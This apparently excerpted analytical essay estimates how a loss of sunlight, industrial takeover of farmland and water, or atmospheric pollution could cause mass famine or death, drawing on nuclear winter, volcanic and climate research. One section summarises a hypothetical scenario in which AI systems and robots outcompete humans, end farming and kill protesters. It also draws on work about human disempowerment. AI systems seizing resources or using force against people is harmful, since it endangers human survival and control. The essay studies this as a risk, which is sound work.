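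Stored grain could help more than the study assumes in the smaller cases. Losing 7% of the harvest each year for five years adds up to 35% of one year's harvest, slightly more than the world now has in store. If grain went where people needed it, the stocks could cover nearly all of the shortfall from 5 Tg of soot. They would help little in the 150 Tg case, because crops would fail for years.

Other assumptions make the toll too low. The model assumes that farmers have all the fuel, fertilizer and pesticides they want, that irrigation water never runs short, and that a hard frost doesn't kill a crop outright. It also assumes that winter wheat loses only as much yield as spring wheat, though winter wheat grows in colder months. The model also leaves out the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground as ozone was destroyed. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss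 following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) calculated that 5 Tg of soot would heat the stratosphere enough to destroy 20–50% of the ozone over populated areas.

The most important omission may be the loss of fuel and fertilizer. If reduced sunlight halved a harvest and infrastructure loss cut the rest by 48%, the figure Moersdorf and colleagues report for wheat and maize, only about 26% of the harvest would remain. Either disruption alone would leave enough food for most people if it were shared ideally, but the two together might not. Multiplying the losses probably exaggerates the damage, since crops short of light and warmth can't use much fertilizer, but nobody seems to have tested the combination properly.

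The study used one climate model, one crop model and, for every load above 5 Tg, a single simulation. Its results for small loads agree with earlier work, in which six other crop models gave a similar or larger loss for 5 Tg. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) used a different crop model for maize and found that world production would fall by 7% with 5 Tg and by 80% with 150 Tg, or 87% with damage from ultraviolet light included. This is useful support for the crop estimates but much weaker support for the climate estimates, because the weather came from the same family of simulations.

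### How much soot would rise?

The best-known objection concerns the first link, which Xia and colleagues took as given. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the war between India and Pakistan that earlier studies had associated with 5 Tg of soot. They simulated the fireball, the spread of fire through a city, the rise of the smoke and then the climate. They found small, brief temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

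When the Los Alamos team put 5 Tg of soot at the height earlier studies had assumed, their climate model produced a cooling much like the one in those studies. Their simulated fires made about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. The two sides therefore largely agree about what soot in the stratosphere would do, but disagree about how it would get there.

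In a 2019 comment, Robock, Toon and Bardeen argued that Reisner's team had modelled a thinly built area with too little to burn, and had stopped the simulation before a real firestorm would have reached full strength. In a firestorm, many fires merge into one column of rising air, which pulls in wind from all sides. Reisner and colleagues defended their result in *Reply to comment by Robock et al* (2019), saying that more fuel had not changed it. Dale Hess compared the groups in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), and also traced their disagreement to the amount of soot and the kind of fire. Critics have also complained that outsiders can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code to repeat the work.

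A third group's results fall between the two. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020) simulated individual fire plumes with a weather model, then put their soot into a global climate model. Plumes that reached only 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on climate. Hotter fires sent more soot into the upper atmosphere and cooled the planet more. According to ZME Science's account of the study, the planet would cool by 1 to 1.5 °C if dense city centres burned, up to three times the effect of Mount Pinatubo, and by little or nothing if only suburbs burned.

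Moisture probably counts against the Los Alamos result. When water vapour in a plume condenses, it releases heat, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022) concluded that researchers shouldn't use dry simulations to study firestorm plumes, and that this called the Los Alamos study, among others, into question. But a moist plume also makes rain, which can wash soot out on the way up, so it's unclear how moisture changes the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere.

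This dispute could decide whether a nuclear war would kill most people. If only a quarter as much soot reached the stratosphere as in the largest scenario, or about 37 Tg, Xia and colleagues' table would give 2.1 billion people without food instead of 5.3 billion. The dispute matters much less for how much darkness people could survive, since that depends on the later links.

### What the National Academies judged uncertain

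The National Academies' committee examined each step from the decision to use nuclear weapons to the effects on society, and concluded that the uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next. It ran no simulations of its own.

The National Academies thought it more plausible that a country would fire about half its arsenal than all of it, and that most targets would lie outside cities. Both would reduce the soot. Researchers also know too little about what modern cities contain and how it would burn. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but the fire at Nagasaki burned only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills shielded parts of the city and there was less to burn. Building materials have changed since then, and nobody knows how well fire brigades could work after an attack.

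The next step is to estimate how high the smoke rises. The committee judged that atmospheric models predict a plume's height well if they are given the right heat from the fire, but fire models often can't supply that figure. The Australian fires give a rough check. The National Academies combined satellite estimates of the smoke at ground level and in the stratosphere, and found that about 28% had reached the stratosphere. The margin of error was 27 percentage points, so the true share could have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

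The results also depend on what the smoke is made of. Some simulations assumed pure black carbon, which absorbs light strongly and rises fast. Smoke from the Australian fires behaved as though it were only about 2.5% black carbon and the rest organic matter. Smoke from a burning city would differ from forest smoke, but the right mixture is unknown.

The physics of dimming is much better understood, because scientists can accurately calculate how light passes through a given layer of particles. But the result depends on the particles' size, shape and coating. Models also differ on how long soot would stay in the atmosphere. In the 5 Tg case, the soot falls to 37% of its starting amount in 2 to 3 years in one model and in more than 8 years in another. After five years, about 14% of the soot would be left in the first model and about 56% in the second.

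The committee described knowledge of the climate system as relatively robust. It was less confident about crops and ecosystems, because nearly all research on climate change concerns slow warming, and it isn't safe to reverse those results to predict sudden cooling. It was least able to predict how people would behave, including whether they would trade, hoard or flee. Behaviour accounts for the entire difference between 2.5 billion deaths and none at 47 Tg, so uncertainty about it matters at least as much as any uncertainty about the physics.

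### The volcanic record

Volcanoes have reduced sunlight many times, though usually by much less than in the larger nuclear war scenarios. Their sulphate doesn't warm in sunlight and rise as soot does, so the haze clears sooner.

The Laki eruption in Iceland began in June 1783 and lasted eight months. It released about 120 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, six times as much as Pinatubo, although most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere. Poisoned pasture and cold killed most of Iceland's livestock, and about a fifth of the people died in the famine that followed. The eruption also did much of its harm thousands of kilometres away, by reducing rainfall. Oman, Robock and colleagues (2006) found in climate simulations that it weakened the African monsoon. The Nile flood was low in 1783 and again in 1784, and a traveller reported that by early 1785 a sixth of Egypt's people had died or left.

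Tambora's eruption in 1815 killed tens of thousands of people on nearby islands, many of them from hunger after ash buried their fields. Farmers in New England sold animals they could no longer feed and ate fish they had previously disliked, and Xia and colleagues assume similar adjustments in livestock and fishing. The world's population didn't fall. Tambora's cooling was comparable to that from 5 Tg of soot at most. The historical record fits the models at that scale, where they give regional famines and a death toll of a few per cent or less, but it can't be used to test them at 47 Tg or above.

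The Toba eruption in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, was far larger. Estimates of the cooling range from about 3.5 °C to more than 10 °C for several years, depending on the climate model and the amount of sulphur assumed. Smith, Marean and colleagues (2018) found tiny shards of Toba's glass at a South African site where people kept living during and after the eruption, and lake sediments in Malawi show no strong cooling at the time. These finds make it hard to defend the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose's 1998 proposal that the eruption reduced humanity to a few thousand people.

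Toba is some evidence that foragers in favourable places could live through a severe reduction in sunlight. It is very weak evidence of how many people would die today, because there were no farms or cities then. A few million people with varied diets, spread over several continents, could lose much of their food in one region and find something else to eat, but wild plants and animals couldn't feed billions.

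### Soot and industry

Plants would respond the same way to a given loss of light and warmth whether a war or an industry caused it, so the later steps in the causal chain these studies describe also apply to an industrial sunlight reduction of the same size and speed.

But soot eventually clears from the stratosphere. If the stratosphere began with 70 Tg and the amount fell to 37% of its previous level every 8.7 years, as in Mills and colleagues' model, about 22 Tg would remain after ten years. If it fell that much every 2.5 years, about 1 Tg would remain. Survivors of a nuclear winter would need to get through something like a decade, whereas disruption from a growing industry would have no such end point.

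To keep the sky dark, an industry would have to keep replacing the soot that falls out. Holding 70 Tg in the stratosphere would take about 8 Tg a year with the longer lifetime and 28 Tg with the shorter one. All the world's fires, stoves and engines emit roughly 8 Tg of black carbon a year, and nearly all of it stays low and washes out within days. Ordinary factories would therefore be unlikely to cause a nuclear winter as a side effect, however many there were. Rockets are an exception, since they release soot directly into the stratosphere. Around 2020 they released about 1,000 tonnes a year there, and maintaining 70 Tg would take at least 8,000 times as much. An industry expanding into space may be able to emit that much, but it could use fuels such as hydrogen that produce no soot.

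A much smaller loss of sunlight could do the same damage if it lasted, because the oceans would have time to cool. A permanent Pinatubo haze, which would block 2.5% of sunlight, is estimated to cool the planet by 3 °C. Extending that estimate in a straight line suggests that a permanent loss of around 8% would eventually cool the planet by 10 °C. A cloud of soot would need to block about half the light to cool farmland that much within a year or two. The extrapolation is crude, since growing ice sheets would add to the cooling and the composition of the haze matters. The full cooling would also take decades or centuries, which would give farmers time to move and change crops. An industry that kept blocking sunlight, and that nobody could stop, could starve most people by blocking a much smaller share than it would need to starve them quickly.

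## Farmland and fresh water taken for industry

Industry could also starve people without blocking sunlight or changing the climate. It could outbid farmers for land and water or seize them, as it could with the gas and sulphur used to make fertilizer.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, meant to kill. Their story for the case where nobody did runs as follows:

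1. Language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common assistants from 2027.
2. Some countries grant robots legal rights, and AI systems move from advising politicians to holding office.
3. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon outdo people at almost everything that earns money. They become the main producers and consumers, and most of the voters.
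4. In more and more regions, solar panels and other machine infrastructure earn more than crops do, so farming stops. In some places pollution that is harmless to machines builds up.
5. People protest, but they have little money or political power, and machines kill those who turn violent.
6. Within a few years of the end of farming worldwide, most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects.

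Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast, so the mechanism matters more than the dates. The mechanism has an economic step, in which people can no longer afford food, and a physical step, in which industry covers the fields.

Neither mass unemployment nor industrial demand for farmland would starve most people on its own. If people lost their jobs but industry had no use for farmland, grain would stay cheap, because machines don't eat it, and unemployed people could farm for one another. If industry wanted the land but people kept their incomes and votes, they could outbid industry or prohibit it from using the land. Some American local governments already prohibit large solar plants, according to the zoning maps in *Optimizing Utility-Scale Solar Siting for Local Economic Benefits and Regional Decarbonization* (2025).

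The scenario also depends on force, because hungry people would try to farm whatever land they could reach if machines didn't stop them. Protesters are killed deliberately, even if the starvation is unintended.

### Losing the means to buy food

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the economic step. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms grow and deliver food because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, most people would lose that income. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete, so good wages in the early years would be poor evidence of safety.

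Human disempowerment by AI could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the economy but live well on investments or state payments. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet basic needs even though the world looks rich, either because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because firms stop maintaining supply chains that serve only people. Only absolute disempowerment leads to famine, and whether it happens depends heavily on the price of land.

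A hectare of cereals yields about 4 tonnes, which would feed 18 people for a year if they ate all of it. At $230 a tonne, the harvest costs them about $50 each. Rosado and Ritchie (2025), in *Land use for biofuels vs. solar*, estimate that a solar park generates about 1 gigawatt-hour per hectare each year. At 4 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity sells for $40,000. To match that revenue, the 18 people would have to pay about $2,200 each. Someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's extreme poverty line, has about $1,100 a year for everything.

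This exaggerates the pressure on land today, because most of the $40,000 pays for the panels. If robots made panels very cheaply, much more would be left to bid for land. But the price of electricity would also fall, unless industry's demand grew as fast as the supply.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same route from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. Much of the remedy it proposes comes at the end of that route, by making sure that people's needs are met. At $50 per person, grain for all 8.3 billion people would cost about $420 billion a year, less than 0.5% of the world economy. At $2,200 per person, it would cost $18 trillion, around 15%. An economy many times larger could afford even that, if whoever controlled it wanted to.

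Landowners are another obstacle to the economic step. A farmer who owns a few hectares can refuse to sell and keep growing food, or sell and become rich. Most people in cities own no farmland, so they lack this protection. It also lasts only as long as the law upholds property rights, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

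*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost power. This is a weakness here, because mass unemployment and rising food prices would give billions of people a reason to interrupt that progress while they could still vote and some of them were still needed in factories.

### How much energy the fields would yield

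FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* (2025) puts cropland at 12% of the world's land, and the FAO figure that Rosado and Ritchie use is 1.57 billion hectares. At an average output of 20 watts per square metre, day and night:

1.57 × 10¹³ m² × 20 W/m² ≈ 314 terawatts

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts. Solar panels on all cropland would supply 16 or 17 times as much, a level that energy use would reach after about four doublings.

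The least certain input is the 20 watts per square metre. Rosado and Ritchie's typical solar park averages about 11 watts per square metre of land, and their upper case comes to just under 20. *Solar PV Power Potential is Greatest Over Croplands* (Adeh, Good and colleagues, 2019) calculated a median of 28 watts for cropland, but that figure is per square metre of panel, without the gaps between rows, and assumes panels much less efficient than today's. An industry short of land could close the gaps and use better panels, so 20 is a reasonable round number. The table shows how much cropland industry would need if it drew all its energy from panels on fields, which is the worst case for farming.

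| Energy use, compared with today | Terawatts | Cropland covered at 20 W/m² | Cropland covered at 11 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 19 | 6% | 11% |
| 2 times | 38 | 12% | 21% |
| 4 times | 76 | 24% | 42% |
| 8 times | 152 | 48% | 85% |
| 16 times | 304 | 97% | more than all |

If countries stopped trading food, losing about half the supply would kill most people. At 20 watts per square metre, industry would take enough cropland to cause that loss at around eight times today's energy use. Farmers could raise this limit by growing only grain for people on the remaining land. At 18 people per hectare, 29% of today's cropland would feed everybody, and half that area would feed half of humanity. Industry would then have to cover about 86% of cropland before most people died, which would happen at 14 times today's energy use. Even this enormous change in farming and diet would therefore less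 than double the limit.

Cropland covers only about 3% of the planet's surface. If industry took fields first, it could starve most people before it covered even that much, when it was still about five doublings from covering the whole planet. This is the strongest physical support so far for the premise that the damage would come early.

World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and at that rate it would take about 165 years to reach 314 terawatts. Solar generation grew by 30%, and if it somehow kept growing that fast, solar power alone would reach 314 terawatts in about 26 years. If industry doubled every year, reaching that level would take four years.

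Industrial output might double five or six times, rather than four, before it needed all the fields. According to the Energy Institute's review, two-thirds of today's energy supply is lost as heat, much of it in engines and power stations. Electricity from solar panels avoids most of that loss, so 314 terawatts of it could do up to fifty times as much useful work as today's supply.

### Deserts and the sea

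One objection is that industry would use unfarmed land first. Deserts get more sun than most farmland, cost little and have few owners to object. Deserts and other barren land cover roughly 2.8 billion hectares, nearly twice the area of cropland. Solar panels there, at 20 watts per square metre, would supply about 29 times today's energy use. If industry also used forests, grassland and all other land before cropland, it could grow to about 120 times today's energy use, or nearly seven doublings. Floating panels on the sea would add more.

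Current practice partly supports the objection. China puts many of its solar projects in remote deserts, as The Star's *Pressed for space, solar farms are getting creative* (2024) reported. Science Feedback's *Will solar panels overrun farmland?* notes that the world's largest solar farms tend to be in deserts, but argues that farmland is often more practical because it is usually flat and already cleared, and lies near roads, power lines and customers. The solar siting study that mapped zoning rules treated 10 degrees as the steepest usable slope for panels, and farmers also prefer level ground.

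*An Artificial Intelligence Dataset for Solar Energy Locations in India* found that 67.6% of the mapped solar farms stood on agricultural land, more than half of it suitable for seasonal crops and the rest under plantations or orchards. The mapping covered only about a fifth of the country's large installations, so the true share could be quite different. *Global Land‐Water Competition and Synergy Between Solar Energy and Agriculture* (Curioni, 2025) found a much lower figure worldwide, with 13–16% of ground-mounted solar plants having replaced cropland.

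Adeh and colleagues claim that fields are the best places for solar panels. Cropland had the highest median output of 17 kinds of land cover, and barren land came fifth, because panels work best in plentiful sun with moderate temperatures, light wind and dry air. This is weak evidence that industry would avoid deserts. In their model, a panel loses only about a twentieth of its output for each 10 °C it warms, while the Sahara gets roughly twice as much sunlight as Germany. Their map also shows high efficiency in the Middle East and southern Africa.

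Unlike solar panels, factories, data centres and ports need cooling water, ships, and workers or spare parts. For now, those are concentrated on coasts and river plains such as the Yangtze delta, where the soil is also very fertile. Long power lines can bring electricity from a desert, as they already do in China, but they take years to plan and build. An industry doubling every year would have a strong reason to use whichever sites were ready soonest, especially if many firms were competing. A single planner with a longer horizon could instead move the whole industry to the desert.

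Farms and solar panels can also share land. Curioni estimates that 22–35% of the world's rain-fed harvested area would keep its yields under suitably spaced panels, and Adeh and colleagues cite trials with lettuce, tomatoes and pasture grass. Shared land produces less electricity per hectare than land used only for panels, so sharing would depend on people still having a say in land use or an AI choosing to spare farmland.

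Even if industry left the fields until last, it would reach them only about three doublings later than if it took them first.

### Crops grown for fuel

Energy buyers already compete for farmland with people who need food. Our World in Data's *Putting solar panels on land used for biofuels would produce enough electricity* (2026) reports that biofuel crops grow on 61 million hectares. About 29 million of these are attributed to animal feed made from the leftovers, which leaves 32 million for fuel, or 2% of the world's cropland. An industry estimate puts the total biofuel area at 112 million hectares, but Our World in Data couldn't find the source of that figure.

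At 18 people per hectare, the 32 million hectares used for biofuels could supply enough calories for nearly 600 million people. They provide about 4% of the world's transport energy. The United States uses about 25 million hectares for around 10% of its petrol supply, according to Sustainability by Numbers' *Biofuels*. Biofuel demand may have contributed to the 2007–08 food price spike, but it has not caused a general famine, because farmers grow enough to cover the loss. Governments created much of the demand by requiring biofuel to be blended into other fuel, so biofuels are only a partial precedent for industry outbidding people on the open market.

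Growing biofuel crops would be a wasteful way for industry to get energy. Crops turn less than 1% of sunlight into plant matter, while solar panels turn 15–20% of it into electricity. On the same land, panels would yield more than 20 times as much energy as biofuels.

So far, solar power has taken much less land than biofuels. It supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, roughly 2,800 terawatt-hours, which would need about 2.8 million hectares if none of the panels were on roofs. If about 15% of that area used to be cropland, solar parks have displaced about 0.4 million hectares of crops, or 0.03% of the world's cropland.

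### Water

Farming uses 72% of the fresh water that people draw from rivers, lakes and wells, according to an FAO report summarised in Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable*. That is about 2,900 of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres drawn each year.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres consume about 0.56 cubic kilometres (560 billion litres) of water a year, including water used to generate their electricity. That is about 1/5,000 of what farms draw, though this somewhat understates data centres' share because the farm figure includes water that flows back to rivers. Data centres' water use would have to double about twelve times to match farming's, compared with four doublings in the land calculation.

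Local competition can still be severe. In 2021, during Taiwan's worst drought in decades, the government stopped irrigation on about 74,000 hectares, roughly a fifth of the island's irrigated land, to save water for homes and industry. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, was using around 156,000 tonnes of water a day. The farmers received compensation and Taiwan could import food, but people without money or influence would have had neither compensation nor imports.

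Taking all the world's irrigation water would probably not kill most people on its own. Irrigated land produces two-fifths of the world's food, so farmers would lose at most that much. Without trade, it would take the loss of half the world's food to kill most people. Losing the water could be enough if farmland were lost too, and countries such as Egypt and Pakistan would lose nearly all their food production.

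A large industry would also have little need for the rivers. Removing the salt from a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours, so replacing all the water that farms draw would take about 1 terawatt, plus the energy to pump it inland. One terawatt is about 5% of today's energy supply and 0.3% of what solar panels on cropland would generate. An industry of that size could make fresh water for itself or for farmers, but it might still drain a river because the river was closer.

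## Air and climate changed by unrestrained industry

Even an industry that left every field and river alone would share the air with people. Its long-lasting gases would spread around the planet within a year or two, and nobody could keep them out. If nothing limited these emissions, some changes in the air would harm people long before others, and the order of many of these changes can be calculated with arithmetic.

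### How much it takes to foul the whole atmosphere

Simpson (2017) put the mass of the atmosphere at 5.15 million billion tonnes, and other estimates since 1965 differ by less than 2%. If a gas harmed people at one part per million by weight, it would take over 5 billion tonnes to bring all the air to that level, more than the 4 billion tonnes of cement the world makes in a year. Most pollutants also don't last. Rain washes smoke and sulphur compounds out of the lower atmosphere in about a week, so to maintain that level of such a substance, industry would have to release 5 billion tonnes every week, or around 270 billion tonnes a year. All the world's mines, wells, farms and forests supply about 100 billion tonnes of material a year.

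Pollution kills people today because it spreads unevenly. The lowest 100 metres of air hold only a little over 1% of the atmosphere's mass, and in still weather smoke can stay there for days. Coal smoke trapped over London in December 1952 killed up to 12,000 people, about 0.15% of the city's population. Harm to the whole planet is more likely to come from gases that build up over centuries, or from substances that can change something else, such as the ozone layer, even at tiny concentrations.

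### Carbon dioxide as a poison

Carbon dioxide is the gas that industry releases in the largest amounts. One part per million (ppm) of it contains 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), and each tonne of carbon makes 3.66 tonnes of carbon dioxide. One ppm therefore weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts this year's concentration at 427.7 ppm and total emissions at 43.3 billion tonnes. Raising the concentration to 1% of the air, or 10,000 ppm, would take

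(10,000 − 428) × 7.8 ≈ 75,000 billion tonnes

At today's rate that would take more than 1,700 years, even if all of the gas stayed in the air. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* estimates that the sea and land plants absorbed a little under half of emissions in 2024.

Known fossil fuels couldn't supply enough carbon dioxide to make up 1% of the air. A common estimate puts all the carbon that might ever be extracted at about 5,000 billion tonnes, which would make some 18,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, a quarter of what is needed. But *o2h no is our oxygen running out* (2010) reports that some analyses put recoverable carbon as high as 25,000 billion tonnes. Burning all of that could just reach 1%, but only if the sea and plants absorbed very little.

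Limestone is a larger potential source of carbon dioxide. Cement kilns drive the gas out of it, and the Earth's crust contains far more limestone than anyone could use. But kilns release only about 1.6 billion tonnes a year this way, and their output would have to double about 15 times before they had added 75,000 billion tonnes.

Even at 1% of the air, or 10,000 ppm, carbon dioxide wouldn't kill healthy adults. The American workplace limit is 5,000 ppm averaged over an eight-hour day, and submarine crews live for months in air with several thousand ppm. The gas kills quickly at around 10%. Each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, so going from 280 to 10,000 ppm, just over five doublings, would mean roughly 15 °C of warming. That is well beyond the range in which scientists have tested this rule, but any plausible warming per doubling would ruin most of the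 world's farming long before the air became dangerous to breathe.

### Why people would not run out of oxygen

Burning fuel also uses up oxygen. The geochemist Wallace Broecker argued in *Science* in 1970 that this loss would always be too small to matter. The Scripps O2 Program, which tracks the decline, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that his basic point is still valid.

Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, give the numbers needed to check it. The atmosphere holds 37,125 petamoles of oxygen (a petamole is 10¹⁵ moles). Burning 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, which is about 416 petamoles, consumes 1.4 times as many molecules of oxygen:

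416 × 1.4 ≈ 580 petamoles, or 1.6% of the supply

Oxygen would fall from 20.9% of the air to 20.6%. At sea level, its pressure would drop by about 2.5 millimetres of mercury from the normal 159. A strong passing storm can cause a change almost as large.

Destroying all plant life wouldn't suffocate anyone either; people would starve long before the air became unbreathable. If photosynthesis stopped everywhere and all vegetation and the organic matter in soil and permafrost rotted, the decay would use another 435 petamoles of oxygen. Together with burning all the fossil fuel, that comes to 2.7% of the atmosphere's oxygen, lowering the oxygen in each breath about as much as climbing a 230-metre hill. Broecker's later essay *Et tu, O2?* also gives a total of "a few percent".

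A few researchers have forecast much larger losses by extending the recent downward curve. Keeling and colleagues reject this method because the curve has to flatten when the fuel runs out. The same objection applies to industry that doubles every year.

A real oxygen shortage developed in Biosphere 2, a sealed building in Arizona. Its designers had filled it with rich soil, and the soil bacteria used oxygen faster than the young plants could make it. After sixteen months the air held 14% oxygen, equivalent to living at 17,000 feet (about 5,200 metres), and the managers had to truck in liquid oxygen for the eight residents. Lowering the whole atmosphere to 14% would mean removing about 12,300 petamoles of oxygen, twelve times as much as would be used by burning all the fossil fuel and losing all the plants and soils.

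The remaining possibility is that industry oxidises the carbon in ordinary rock. This carbon is too thinly spread to be worth burning, but there is enough of it to use up all the oxygen in the air. If the rock were 1% carbon, industry would have to dig up and fully oxidise a layer around 30 metres thick across all the world's land to lower the air's oxygen to 14%. By then it would already have reached planetary conversion.

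### Warming and the limits of the body

If industry burned all 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon over a century or more, and the sea and plants took up half, carbon dioxide would reach about 1,600 ppm and eventually warm the planet by 7 or 8 °C. If it burned everything within a decade, the sea would have little time to absorb carbon, and the concentration could briefly reach about 2,800 ppm, which would warm the planet by 10 °C if it lasted. Keeling and colleagues describe a high-emission case that burns roughly two-thirds of the fuel, for which a model gives peaks of 1,200 ppm and 5.2 °C of warming.

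By a rough estimate that assumes crop losses rise linearly with warming, it would take about 16 °C to starve most people, but heat might make much of the world unlivable well before that.

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to get rid of it. When the air is hotter than skin (about 35 °C), only evaporating sweat can remove this heat, and sweat evaporates slowly in humid air. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it, reflects both heat and humidity and is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even a naked person sitting in the shade, in front of a fan and with plenty to drink, couldn't lose heat.

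Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber's *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010) took a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C as the limit of human heat tolerance and found that wet-bulb temperatures at the time never exceeded about 31 °C. In its climate simulations, some regions began to cross the limit with 7 °C of global warming. At 11 to 12 °C, these regions included the places where most people now live. Raymond, Matthews and Horton (2020) later found that weather stations on the Persian Gulf coast and in Pakistan had already recorded wet-bulb temperatures above 35 °C for an hour or two, so the limit may be closer than the simulations suggested.

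Laboratory tests have lowered the estimated limit of human heat tolerance. Daniel Vecellio, Larry Kenney and colleagues at Penn State (2022) had young, healthy adults do light activity in a chamber as the heat or humidity slowly rose. At wet-bulb temperatures of about 31 °C in humid air, and 25 to 28 °C in hotter, drier air, their body temperatures began to climb without levelling off. Older people have lower limits. At the University of Ottawa, Robert Meade and colleagues (2025) kept volunteers above their limits for up to nine hours. The volunteers' body temperatures kept rising, and many couldn't finish.

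If the limit is about 4 °C lower than Sherwood and Huber assumed, the places where most people now live might exceed it with perhaps 7 °C of warming, which burning the known fossil fuels could cause. That much warming wouldn't necessarily kill most people. Above the limit, body temperature rises, but death usually takes hours of exposure. Many places would exceed it only on their worst days, and people could shelter in cellars, water or air-conditioned rooms, or move to Canada or Siberia. The danger would be greatest if power failed or people had to work outdoors.

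This assessment could change if low clouds break up at around 1,300 ppm and add another 8 °C, as the model that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites suggests. That result is uncertain, but if it is right, warming would pass 14 °C, and burning known fossil fuels would be enough to exceed even Sherwood and Huber's higher limit across most of the inhabited world.

### Fast growth does less damage to the climate

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so its harm depends on total emissions, while industry's demand for farmland depends on its size at the time. A very fast expansion would therefore take over farmland before it ruined the climate. At 3% growth a year, emissions would add up to about 10,000 billion tonnes by the third doubling, some 70 years from now, and the planet would eventually be nearly 6 °C warmer than before industrialization. If emissions doubled every year, the total after three doublings would be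 only about 440 billion tonnes, which would add about 0.2 °C to the warming that people have already caused. The oceans also take decades to heat up, so much of the warming from a very fast expansion would come after it had ended.

Adding the full harm from coal to the full loss of farmland would count the same industrial growth twice. Industry that ran on solar panels would need a great deal of land and emit little carbon dioxide, while industry that ran on coal would need little land and warm the planet. Growth in energy use is already moving towards the first pattern. Global Carbon Budget reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the increase in energy demand, and projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% this year, partly because of the war with Iran. Advanced AI would probably expand using whichever energy source was cheapest and fastest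 to build, and recent prices favour solar.

### Smoke, sulphur and acid

Fine particles kill more people today than any other form of pollution. *State of Global Air 2024*, by the Health Effects Institute, attributed 4.7 million deaths in 2021 to outdoor fine particles, about 0.06% of the world's people. The particles get deep into the lungs and cause heart attacks, strokes and lung disease, mostly in older people after years of exposure. Delhi's air contains around twenty times the World Health Organization's recommended limit. One estimate is that this shortens lives there by roughly eight years, but the city's population keeps growing.

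Yearly deaths from airborne particles would have to rise almost ninetyfold for half of humanity to die from them within ten years. Emissions would probably have to rise by more than that, because each extra unit of pollution does less harm when the air is already dirty. Nobody has data from a whole population breathing air that polluted, so this is closer to a guess than an estimate.

Sulphur dioxide from chimneys makes the same kind of haze as a volcanic eruption does. Industry emits about 75 million tonnes of it a year, nearly four times as much as Pinatubo did. Most of this washes out of the air within days, so industry has to emit several times as much as the volcano did, every year, to match the eruption's brief 0.5 °C of cooling. Cooling the planet by 10 °C this way would take at least twenty times today's emissions, and probably far more, because each extra tonne has less effect as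 the haze thickens.

The haze also currently offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases. If a coal-burning expansion stopped abruptly, the haze would clear in weeks but the carbon dioxide would remain, so the planet would warm faster for some years afterward.

The same sulphur falls as acid rain. It killed the fish in many Scandinavian and North American lakes and damaged forests in central Europe, but it did much less harm to crops. An American government programme that studied acid rain throughout the 1980s found no consistent loss of yields at the acidity then common, and farmers can correct acid soil by spreading crushed limestone. They would need far more limestone if emissions rose tenfold, but the acid would probably raise their costs without causing famine.

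### Two kinds of ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. In the stratosphere it absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, which damages living cells. If all the ozone above a typical place came down to the surface, it would form a layer only about 3 millimetres thick.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are harmless near the ground. Over decades they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring, and by the 1990s less than half the former amount remained there at the low point. The world was making about a million tonnes of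 CFCs a year in the 1980s. Chlorine in the air never reached four parts per billion, while carbon dioxide has risen by almost 150 parts per million.

Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out gases that destroy ozone, and every country eventually joined. A UN assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. When emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, measurements from monitoring stations showed that much of the rise came from eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years. The phase-out worked because few companies made CFCs, substitutes were available, and governments could make the companies obey. An industry that no government could control would not meet the last condition.

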